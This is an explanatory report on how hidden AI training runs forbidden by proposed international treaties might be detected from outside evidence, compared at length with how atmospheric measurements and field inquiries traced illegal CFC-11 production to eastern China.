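# Detecting Hidden AI Training Runs from Power, Heat, Chip Supply and Cloud Records, Compared with the Tracing of Banned CFC-11 Emissions

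## What a hidden training run is and what it means to detect one

A hidden training run is a secret attempt to train an AI model that an international agreement forbids or requires its developer to declare. No such agreement exists yet. Several groups of researchers have proposed one, mostly because they fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control, and they all have to explain how one party would find out that another was cheating. A state that breaks the rules is unlikely to let inspectors in, so the other parties would need evidence from outside: the electricity a data centre draws, the heat it sheds, the chips its owner obtained and the payments involved. Indirect evidence has exposed a hidden treaty violation before. In 2018 and 2019, scientists used it to work out that somebody was still producing CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, and that much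 of it came from eastern China.

### Training runs, chips and data centres

A large AI model is a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, software runs a batch of examples through it, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. A training run is one such process from start to finish. It produces a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chip.

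Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, so the two relate as distance does to speed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) treat total FLOP as a key determinant of what a model can do, and cite an estimate that the computing power behind the top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion over fourteen years. They concede that FLOP is only a proxy for danger, but inspectors can count it before the model exists, whereas tests of a finished model come late and can miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

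A single Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, would need decades to finish even the smallest training run that any of the proposals would ban outright, so developers split the work across thousands of chips. Those chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so developers pack them into one building or campus with enough power and cooling for all of them. The hope of detecting a secret run from outside depends on this concentration. The concentration may not last, because developers are also working on training methods that need less communication between chips and could spread a run over many scattered sites.

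### The proposed limits

The strictest published proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Two other 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, are at the permissive end and set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

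*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give specific numbers. The table shows the compute thresholds as listed in the paper. An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up chips of different types, equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

| Proposal | Bans runs above | Oversight starts at | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP, approval and monitoring | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
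| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, licence | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, licence | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The 10^25 entry needs some caution because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that figure as an example of an initial ceiling above which training would get closer scrutiny, rather than be banned. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the team may have meant the stricter reading.

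How strict these limits are depends on how much compute developers already use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, would have left all of them legal. A ban at 10^24 would forbid runs as large as some that several companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone can download. They justify such a low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and that setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

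The thresholds at which oversight starts matter more for detection than the thresholds for outright bans. Under the strictest proposal, a run of 10^23 FLOP is legal only if the authorities have approved it, so detection would have to reach runs a hundred times smaller than the smallest one banned outright. The hardware rule has an even lower threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. No one has suggested that satellites could detect a cluster that small.

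The thresholds would also have to fall as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, which is close to the line below which their plan requires no monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself. They propose banning the research that produces such gains, which they admit is controversial. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have a panel of experts lower the limit at regular intervals, which would make the inspectors' task harder each time.

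### No agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement bans training runs, caps their size or obliges states to declare them. Any such agreement would need China and the United States, whose two recent understandings on AI do not limit training. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

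Prospects for more international AI governance are mixed. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency*, 2026). Miotti was still urging a ban on superintelligent AI in September (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

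Some existing law is related to this subject but does not cover it. The European Union's AI Act sets a FLOP threshold, but a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties and may continue training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### An undeclared facility and a forbidden run

A party could break a treaty on training in two ways. It could operate a facility that the other parties do not know about, or use a known facility for a run that the treaty forbids. In the second case, it might declare that ten thousand chips are answering customers' questions while they are training a new model. Wasil and colleagues call the two violations unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs.

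An undeclared facility draws power, gives off heat and contains chips that somebody bought, so an observer outside the country can look for signs of it. A forbidden run inside a declared facility needs no new building or chips, and it may add little to power use, since the machines would have been running anyway. To detect it, an observer has to find out what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten list several measures for this, nearly all of which require the suspect's consent: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network sensors beside the machines, reporting mechanisms built into the chips, and repeating a declared computation to see whether the result matches.

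Some violations fall in between, such as a declared hall that holds thirty thousand chips when its owner reported twenty thousand. What counts as a violation also depends on the wording of the treaty. If it limits only the size of runs, an undeclared cluster is only grounds for suspicion. Under the 16-chip rule of Scher and colleagues, the undeclared cluster is itself the violation, so an accuser need not show that anyone trained anything on it, only that it exists and was not declared. Outside evidence is best suited to establishing facts of that kind, which is a strong argument for the rule, although it also outlaws many small clusters whose owners have no interest in frontier AI.

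Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden facilities the weakest part of any such regime. They reason that a declared site can in the worst case be shut down, and that new advanced chips can be traced from the factory because only a handful of companies make them. Inspectors have no such means of controlling an unknown site, and the smaller it is, the more it resembles an ordinary building. This argument is sound if inspectors have continuous access to the declared sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, but they leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without that access, a run inside a declared facility could well be harder to catch than one at a hidden site.

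### What it means to detect a violation

Wasil and colleagues say verification should be early and reliable, meaning it should detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage and should be very likely to detect it. Speed matters more here than in many treaties because a training run ends. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires far more intrusive measures. Three more quantities are needed to judge reliability.

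A method's detection limit is the smallest violation it can distinguish from normal variation at a stated error rate. The error rate must be stated because an analyst can nearly always detect smaller violations by accepting more false alarms. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Its detection limit is therefore somewhere near 10 megawatts, at least when owners are not hiding their facilities.

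The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a method flags. If a screen of electricity records flags five of every hundred ordinary factories as secret data centres, its false positive rate is 5%.

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are violations, before any test. If one in a thousand large facilities has a hidden, forbidden run, the base rate is 0.1%.

Together these determine how much an alarm is worth. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and d for the chance that the method flags a real violation. The share of flagged cases that are real violations is then

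b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

If only one of the thousand facilities is a violator, a method that never misses (d = 1) but has a 5% false positive rate would flag the violator and about 50 innocent sites. Each alarm would then have about a 2% chance of being correct. Raising that chance to one half would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

Lower thresholds make this worse because they bring in more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 5% false positive rate would produce between 17 and 66 false alarms at the higher threshold and between 500 and 1,500 at the lower one. These counts exclude other kinds of buildings that use similar amounts of electricity. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection or a mistaken diplomatic accusation.

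A correct detection still requires attribution, which means tying the violation to a place, then to an owner, then to a prohibited act. Thermal images could establish the place by showing that a windowless hall in an industrial park gives off heat day and night. Land and purchase records that link the hall to a company would establish the owner. If a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, computing logs showing that the hall's chips spent three months on a single run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would establish the act.

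The steps do not always come in that order. Chip sales can reveal who owns the chips long before anyone knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its catalogue of identified sites accounts for only 15% of the total. When a forbidden run takes place inside a declared facility, the declaration already gives the place and the owner, so only the run itself remains to be detected.

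### CFC-11 as a test case

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 and since ratified by every member of the United Nations, bans the production and consumption of listed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas used mainly to expand insulating foam. Industrialised countries had to stop making CFC-11 by 1996 and developing countries, including China, by 2010, with narrow exemptions. The ban does not cover gas that escapes from old products. Foams and refrigerators made before the deadlines hold a large stock of CFC-11, known as the bank, which leaks out over decades. Finding the gas in the air is therefore not enough to prove that someone has broken the ban, just as a large electricity bill is not enough to prove that someone is training an AI model.

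The CFC-11 case is a fair test because it shares the features that would make a covert training run hard to find. The treaty had banned the activity, those who continued it had good reason to hide because exposure meant closure and penalties, and the scientists who raised the alarm had no access to the factories. CFC-11 was easier to detect in one respect, because it has no natural source and stays in the atmosphere for about half a century. Every tonne that escaped therefore added to a concentration that instruments on other continents could measure, whereas the heat from a training run dissipates within hours and is the same as heat from any other machine.

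## Global air measurements: how the banned CFC-11 emissions were noticed

The first public evidence that somebody was still making CFC-11 came from scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who had measured the gas in clean air for decades. After 2012, its concentration fell more slowly. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) concluded that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams (Gg, thousands of tonnes) a year. It gave unreported new production as the most likely cause.

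### The measurements

NOAA collected air at twelve remote sites, from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. About once a week, staff filled a pair of flasks when the wind blew from a clean direction and sent them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The air that reaches remote sites has already mixed over long distances, so a few samples can represent a large part of the atmosphere.

Three measurement systems analysed the air, each using a gas chromatograph, which separates gases by how fast they travel through a tube. In Boulder, one system measured the CFC-11 in the flasks with an electron capture detector, which responds strongly to gases containing chlorine, and another used a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged fragments of molecules by mass. The third consisted of automatic instruments at six of the sites, which sampled the air several times a day and also used electron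 capture detectors. NOAA kept the mass spectrometer's calibration separate from the others', so a slow drift in one would not have shown up in the other. After an upgrade in 2009, the two flasks in a pair typically agreed to within 0.25 parts per trillion (ppt), or about 0.1% of the CFC-11 in the air.

The concentration of CFC-11 in the air peaked at about 265 parts per trillion (ppt) around 1994 and had fallen to about 229 ppt by 2017, according to a later assessment by the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). Scientists had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002, as reported production approached zero and the bank of CFC-11 held in old foam and equipment shrank. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ± 0.3 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012. This was already odd,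 but errors in the estimates of the bank could have explained it.

The later change was harder to dismiss. From mid-2015 to mid-2017, the concentration fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 ppt a year, and all three measurement systems recorded the slowdown. The expected decline for 2015–2017 was 2.5 ppt a year, according to *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a NOAA fact sheet released with the paper.

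### From concentrations to emissions

Emissions can rise while the concentration is still falling, as long as the atmosphere destroys the gas faster than people release it. To work out the emissions, scientists use a mass balance, which infers a hidden flow from the known flows and the change in the total. In its simplest form, it treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

rate of change = emissions / m − concentration / lifetime

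Here m is the number of gigagrams needed to raise the global concentration by 1 ppt. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that 100 Gg of CFC-11 would raise it by 4.3 ppt, so m is about 23. The lifetime is the average time a molecule survives before ultraviolet light breaks it up, nearly always in the stratosphere. Montzka and colleagues used 57.5 years for their main estimates. Rearranging the equation gives the unknown:

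emissions = m × (rate of change + concentration / lifetime)

Between 2002 and 2012 the CFC-11 concentration averaged roughly 245 ppt, so destruction removed about 245 / 57.5 = 4.3 ppt a year. The concentration fell by only 2.1 ppt a year, so emissions replaced the other 2.2 ppt, or about 50 Gg a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration was near 230 ppt. Destruction removed 4.0 ppt a year but the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, so emissions must have replaced 3.0 ppt, or 69 Gg a year. On this rough calculation, annual emissions were about 19 Gg higher in the second period.

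The published figures for CFC-11 emissions are 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016, a rise of 13 ± 5 Gg a year. The rough estimate of the rise is higher, at 19 Gg a year, partly because it uses the 1.0 ppt a year decline in concentration from the last two years of data, whereas the published rise is an average over 2014–2016. Each 0.1 ppt a year in the rate of decline changes the estimate by 2.3 Gg a year, so if the concentration fell by 1.2 ppt a year over the longer period, the estimate would drop to about 15 Gg a year.

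The single box also leaves out the years that air takes to reach the part of the stratosphere where CFC-11 breaks up. While the concentration is falling, the stratosphere therefore contains older air with slightly more of the gas than the surface measurements imply. This makes destruction a little faster than the one-box equation assumes, so past emissions must have been a little higher to offset it, which raises the estimate from 50 Gg towards 54 Gg. To allow for this, Montzka and colleagues used a model with three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. A separate twelve-box model gave similar results.

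### Two further signs of new emissions

Faulty calibration or slower destruction of CFC-11 could have caused the change in the global trend, so the team looked for other effects that new emissions should have had.

One sign of the emissions was a wider gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the two hemispheres. People release most CFC-11 north of the equator, and air takes about a year to mix across it, so the northern concentration stays slightly higher as long as emissions continue. Chipperfield and colleagues put the gap at 1.8 ppt in 2012 and 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. It had last been that wide in the late 1990s, when countries still reported making more than 50 Gg of CFC-11 a year. A drifting instrument would not have widened the gap, because it would have shifted the readings for both hemispheres by about the same amount.

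The gap was better evidence that emissions had risen than of how much they had risen. In computer simulations with constant emissions after 2012, the gap did not grow. In simulations that included the rise in emissions, it grew by more or less than the measured amount, depending on the details of the model.

The other sign came from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. In autumn, polluted air from Asia often reaches it, carrying HCFC-22, a refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent, both of which eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The concentrations of these two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The other two gases had arrived in the same way throughout, so a change in the wind could not easily explain the new correlation. The correlation also gave the first indication that the source was in eastern Asia,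 although Hawaii is too far away for measurements there to map the emissions reliably.

### Rival explanations

The most serious alternative explanation was a change in stratospheric circulation. If less air reached the region where ultraviolet light destroys CFC-11, the surface concentration would fall more slowly without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with two three-dimensional atmospheric models that used recorded winds. When they kept emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so the winds could not account for the whole slowdown. When they included the full rise in emissions from the three-box model, the simulated concentration fell too slowly. Most of that mismatch disappeared when they used the 2012 winds for every later year, which implied that unusual winds had contributed to the slowdown. They concluded that the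 true rise in emissions might be as little as half their estimate.

Later work has made such a large correction unlikely. Chipperfield and colleagues report an analysis that combined NOAA's data with data from a second international network, AGAGE, and explicitly corrected for the effect of the winds. Even with that correction, estimated emissions were 13 ± 7 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

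Slower mixing between the hemispheres could explain the wider gap in CFC-11 between them only if the average time for air to cross the equator had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years. That would have affected other gases too, but the team checked the refrigerants HCFC-22 and HFC-134a and found that the crossing time had changed by less than 10%.

Chemical plants can also make CFC-11 by accident, for instance while producing HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small and thought operators would capture most of the gas and recycle or destroy it. They had no measurements to support this judgement about industrial practice, so they ruled out this explanation less firmly than the others.

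The remaining possibility was that the bank had started to leak faster, which would not break the treaty. An industry-based estimate put the bank at 1,420 Gg in 2008. Subtracting the emissions of the following years leaves a little under 1,000 Gg by 2016, when about 68 Gg escaped. The share of the bank escaping each year would have had to rise from about 4% to 7%. NOAA called a doubling of this share very unlikely. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but demolition should have increased gradually, and first in the rich countries that installed most of the foam. Emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014.

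Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) reopen this question in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, arguing that earlier estimates used overly rigid lifespans for buildings and refrigerators and did not account enough for their disposal. Without any unreported production, their model gives average emissions of 43 Gg a year for 2014–2018 (range 26 to 56), compared with 69 ± 10 Gg from air measurements. In China, emissions from the bank alone could have grown from 8 to 11 Gg a year.

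They make a good case that the bank contributed to the rise and that earlier work may have overestimated illegal production. But their central estimate is far too low to account for the measured emissions, and they accept that some unreported production took place. The later fall in emissions is also hard to explain by leaks from the bank. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, soon after the discovery became public. Publicity gave illegal producers a strong reason to stop but would not have slowed leaks from old foam.

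### How the assumed lifetime and bank size change the answer

Nobody knows the lifetime of CFC-11 precisely. An international review in 2013 recommended 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67. The table shows the results of the one-box calculation for different lifetimes, with everything else kept the same.

| Assumed lifetime (years) | Emissions, 2002–2012 (Gg a year) | Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 (Gg a year) | Rise (Gg a year) |
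|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 83 | 100 | 17 |
| 52 | 60 | 79 | 19 |
| 57.5 | 50 | 69 | 19 |
| 67 | 36 | 56 | 20 |

The estimate of total emissions in the earlier period is more than twice as high with the shortest atmospheric lifetime for CFC-11 as with the longest. The estimated rise barely changes, because an error in the lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods by almost the same amount. The evidence that emissions rose therefore does not depend on knowing the lifetime precisely.

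The lifetime matters much more for estimating how much of the total was illegal, because that depends on how much the bank was leaking. Researchers traditionally estimate the bank by subtracting all past emissions from all past production. Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone*, showed that the result is very sensitive to its inputs. With a lifetime of 45 years, estimated past emissions are so high that the bank would have been empty by 2010, and all later emissions would have to come from new production. With a lifetime that averages about 63 years, nearly 1,000 Gg would have remained. Raising the production figures by 5% makes the 2011 bank about 50% larger, because the bank is a small difference between two large totals.

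Researchers used a Bayesian method to estimate the CFC-11 "bank", the gas still held in existing products such as insulating foam. They started with plausible ranges for past production and leakage rates, simulated the bank many times, and gave more weight to the combinations that matched the emissions derived from air measurements. Their results suggested that production since 1955 was about 13% higher than earlier assessments assumed, and that the bank was larger than official estimates. Even this larger bank could explain emissions only up to 2012, so the later rise required another source.

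A follow-up study, *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* (Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), estimated the lifetime and the bank together, using data on three CFCs. The estimated lifetime was 49 years, with a 95% range of 44 to 55. Total emissions rose by about 11 Gg a year between 2002–2012 and 2014–2016, close to the original estimate. Over the same period, emissions from the bank fell by about 12 Gg a year as it drained. New sources had to account for both that fall and the overall rise, so the study's estimate of unexpected emissions in 2014–2016 was 23 Gg a year, with a 95% range of 14 to 36.

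This is a better measure of the violation than the rise alone, because falling emissions from the bank can offset new ones. But it assumes that the bank kept leaking at a constant percentage rate after 2010. If Liu and colleagues are right that more old products were reaching the end of their lives, the bank's emissions fell less and the illegal share was smaller. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate total excess emissions for 2012–2019 at between 120 and 440 Gg, depending on how much the bank was expected to release. Scientists could therefore be fairly sure that a violation had occurred, even though estimates of its size varied more than threefold.

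### Why the method worked

The violation was much easier to notice because CFC-11 had almost no lawful new source. From 2010, countries reported making less than 0.5 Gg a year, and air trapped in old polar snow confirms that the gas has no natural sources. Only leakage from the bank, the CFC-11 still held in older foams and equipment, could hide a violation, and that leakage was unlikely to change quickly.

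Detection is much harder when a chemical has lawful uses, as is the case with carbon tetrachloride, the usual raw material for CFC-11. The same networks monitor it, but industry still legally produces it to make other chemicals, with production of about 203 Gg in 2014. Its global emissions have exceeded expectations for years, and scientists do not fully understand why. When East Asian emissions fell by about 5 Gg between 2016 and 2019, global estimates did not reflect the change. AI chips are more like carbon tetrachloride than CFC-11 because they have many lawful uses.

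CFC-11's long lifetime also made the emissions easier to notice. An extra 13 Gg raises the global concentration by only about 0.6 ppt (0.25%), but the increases from a continuing violation add up from year to year.

Detecting such a small change also required a long and consistent record. NOAA began analysing flasks of air from five sites in 1977, and the later data were useful only because scientists knew how the gas had behaved before 2012. Calibration was still a problem. Between 2008 and 2012, NOAA's electron capture instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's, a difference equivalent to nearly 5 Gg of emissions a year. NOAA largely removed this difference by revising its calibration scale in 2016.

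### The detection limit and the delay

Measurement error alone makes the estimate for a single year uncertain by 1.5 to 3 Gg. Variations in the winds typically add about 6 Gg of error, and sometimes as much as 10 Gg, but much of this averages out over three to five years.

Montzka and colleagues gave an error of ± 5 Gg a year for the comparison of multi-year averages, and the later analysis gave ± 7. If a rise has to exceed twice the error to count as a detection, the detection limit was 10 Gg a year by the first estimate and 14 by the second, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of existing emissions. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a false alarm in about one in forty comparisons, and the method would miss a real rise exactly at the limit about half the time. The actual rise of 13 Gg a year fell just short of the second limit, so the hemispheric gap and the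 Mauna Loa data were an important part of the case.

The detection limit is higher for production, which is what the treaty bans, than for emissions. The new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which traps most of it, so Chipperfield and colleagues infer that production was two to four times as large as the extra emissions. An increase of 10 to 14 Gg in emissions would correspond to roughly 20 to 55 Gg of illegal production a year, compared with a peak in world production of about 350 Gg a year in the 1980s. A single plant making a few Gg (a few thousand tonnes) a year would have been too small to detect in the global data.

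Detection was also slow. Emissions started to rise in 2013, but the estimate for that year, 59 ± 5 Gg, was barely distinguishable from the earlier average. The estimate for 2014 rose to 69 Gg, but unusual winds can distort any one year, and a strong El Niño in 2015 and 2016 made the next two years' estimates harder to interpret. Calculating a calendar year's emissions also requires measurements up to the middle of the following year. The team submitted its paper in November 2017, with emission estimates up to 2016, and *Nature* published it online on 16 May 2018, about five years after the rise began. At 13 Gg a year, the additional emissions had reached about 50 Gg by the end of 2017.

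## Regional air measurements and field inquiries: how the CFC-11 was traced to eastern China

Measurements at remote sites had shown that CFC-11 emissions were rising, and data from Mauna Loa suggested a source in eastern Asia. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published admissions by Chinese companies that they were using the banned gas. In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China had roughly doubled, with most of the increase around the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

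### Plumes at two island stations

Scientists cannot locate a source from remote stations because the air there is too well mixed. They need a station close enough for pollution to arrive as a distinct plume, with instruments that sample many times a day.

Two stations near China met these conditions. Gosan is on Jeju Island in South Korea, across the Yellow Sea from Shandong, and belongs to the AGAGE network. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies takes the measurements at Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. On most days, the CFC-11 reading at each station stays near a slowly changing baseline, the concentration in clean air. When the wind blows from an industrial region, the reading rises above the baseline for hours or days and then drops back.

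Several of the scientists described the search in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. After the global rise became public, they checked measurements from stations around the world. Most of the measurements from North America and Europe were consistent with a gradual decline in nearby emissions, but the spikes at Gosan and Hateruma had been growing since 2013. Evidence had therefore been accumulating there for about five years before the global result gave anyone a strong reason to look for it.

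Bigger spikes could mean that emissions had risen, or that the wind had blown more often from a region whose emissions had not changed. To tell which, and to locate the source, the scientists needed to know where each plume had come from.

### Working back from plumes to sources

Inverse modelling uses measured concentrations and wind data to estimate where emissions came from and how large they were. It starts by subtracting the baseline from each reading, which leaves the concentration added by the plume.

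Next, a computer model releases many virtual air parcels at the station and traces them back in time along the recorded winds. The parcels pick up pollution only near the ground, so the model adds up how long they spent there over each square of a grid. In one calculation, for Mauna Loa, scientists tracked 100,000 parcels for up to 30 days on a grid of squares about 30 kilometres wide. The result is a sensitivity for each square, meaning how much the station's reading would rise if that square emitted one more gigagram a year.

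Each reading then gives one equation:

plume height = sum over all squares of (sensitivity × emissions) + error

The wind model supplies the sensitivities, the instrument measures the plume height, and the emissions are the unknowns. Even with thousands of readings, very different emission maps can fit the data about equally well, because a plume that crossed three provinces could have picked up its CFC-11 in any of them.

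To choose among these maps, the scientists start with a prior, a first guess at the emissions in each square and how wrong it might be. A Bayesian calculation then adjusts the guess to fit the readings, and changes it most where the readings carry the most information. For a single region, if the errors are normally distributed, the new estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (prior / p² + measured / m²) / (1 / p² + 1 / m²)

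Here p is the uncertainty of the prior and m is the uncertainty of the value that the measurements alone would give.

Suppose the prior for a region is 6 ± 6 Gg a year and the measurements alone imply 14 ± 2. The formula gives 13.2 ± 1.9, which depends mostly on the measurements. If the region were much further from the station, so that the measurements implied 14 ± 20, the formula would give 6.7 ± 5.7, which is close to the prior. An inversion will therefore produce a number for every square on the map, including squares for which the station's measurements provide almost no information. The scientists marked those areas on their maps and left them out of the totals.

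### The rise in eastern China

Rigby and colleagues used two wind models, NAME and FLEXPART, and ran two inversion methods with each. Averaged over the four combinations, emissions from eastern mainland China rose from 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 ± 1.7 in 2014–2017. They gave the increase as 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year and found no significant increase in any other eastern Asian country.

The agreement between the four methods shows that the result did not depend on one group's statistical choices. It is weaker evidence than four independent studies would have been, since all four used the same readings and each wind model served two of them. Later checks, in an extended analysis with data up to 2019, addressed some of the remaining doubts:

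- The scientists tried a prior that spread emissions evenly over land and another that followed population, and the two gave consistent results.
- They ran the inversions with data from each station alone as well as from both.
- They picked out the plumes that had passed near the ground only over China, and compared their average height at Gosan with the estimated emissions from year to year.
- They confirmed that the stations' sensitivity to eastern China had not changed much since 2008, which rules out a lasting shift in the wind as the cause.

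Eastern China accounted for 64 ± 32% of the global rise when the scientists calculated that rise from one network's data, and 41 ± 20% when they used the other's. These percentages correspond to global increases of about 11 and 17 Gg a year, which left between 4 and 10 Gg a year without a known origin.

If a rise again has to exceed twice its error to count as a detection, the detection limit for eastern China was about 6 Gg a year, and the actual rise was only just above that. This limit is roughly half the one for the global data, so the regional measurements could detect a smaller violation and roughly locate it, but only in the part of the world that the two stations covered.

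### What the two stations could not see

The air measurements covered a group of eastern provinces that hold about 35% of China's people. The maps showed the increase concentrated around Shandong and Hebei, but they could not resolve areas much smaller than groups of provinces. Those two provinces together have well over 100 million inhabitants and a very large chemical industry, so inspectors could not have used the maps to choose which factory to visit.

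The success was partly luck. The scientists acknowledged in Dialogue Earth that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. Sources in India, Russia, South America and most of Africa would also have gone untraced, because those places had little or no suitable monitoring. No other monitored region showed a rise, which is reassuring about western Europe but does not rule out a rise in most of these places. The missing 4 to 10 Gg could have come from any of them, or from the rest of China.

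### New production or old foam

The CFC-11 could have leaked from China's existing bank, so finding the region did not show whether anyone there had broken the treaty. Rigby and colleagues concluded that new production and use was the likely cause. Emissions from the region had more than doubled within a few years, whereas leaks from a bank should change only slowly.

Liu and colleagues estimated that leaks from China's whole bank grew from 8 to 11 Gg a year, which is too little growth to overturn this conclusion. If the visible region had 35% of that growth, in line with its share of the population, the bank would explain about 1 Gg of the 7 Gg rise. The population share may be too low, since 35% of 8 Gg is only about 3 Gg and the station measurements implied 6.4 Gg even before the rise. But even if the region held 80% of China's leaking foam, enough to account for all of the earlier emissions,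 its share of the growth would be only 2.4 Gg, about a third of the rise.

The first regional study found no clear rise in CFC-12 emissions to match the rise in CFC-11, although a plant that makes one normally makes some of the other. Factories make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces chlorine atoms with fluorine. Replacing one atom gives CFC-11, and replacing a second gives CFC-12, a refrigerant that the treaty also bans. Illegal producers might have adjusted the reaction to make very little CFC-12, or captured it and sold it for use in sealed cooling equipment, from which it would escape slowly.

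The extended analysis partly resolved this. Emissions of CFC-12, a by-product of making CFC-11, should have been falling as the region's old equipment leaked less, but after 2013 they were higher than expected. So were emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. An excess over a falling trend is harder to detect than an outright increase, and its estimated size depends on how fast emissions should have fallen. Still, it is hard to explain the combined emissions of CFC-11, its by-product and its raw material by leaking foam.

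### The field inquiry

EIA had questioned companies and reached a similar conclusion ten months before Rigby and colleagues published theirs. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) appeared on 9 July, less than eight weeks after the global study. It reported evidence from eighteen companies in ten provinces that Chinese manufacturers were using CFC-11 to make rigid polyurethane foam, mainly for insulating buildings. Some companies moulded the foam into panels, and others supplied it as a spray for use on site.

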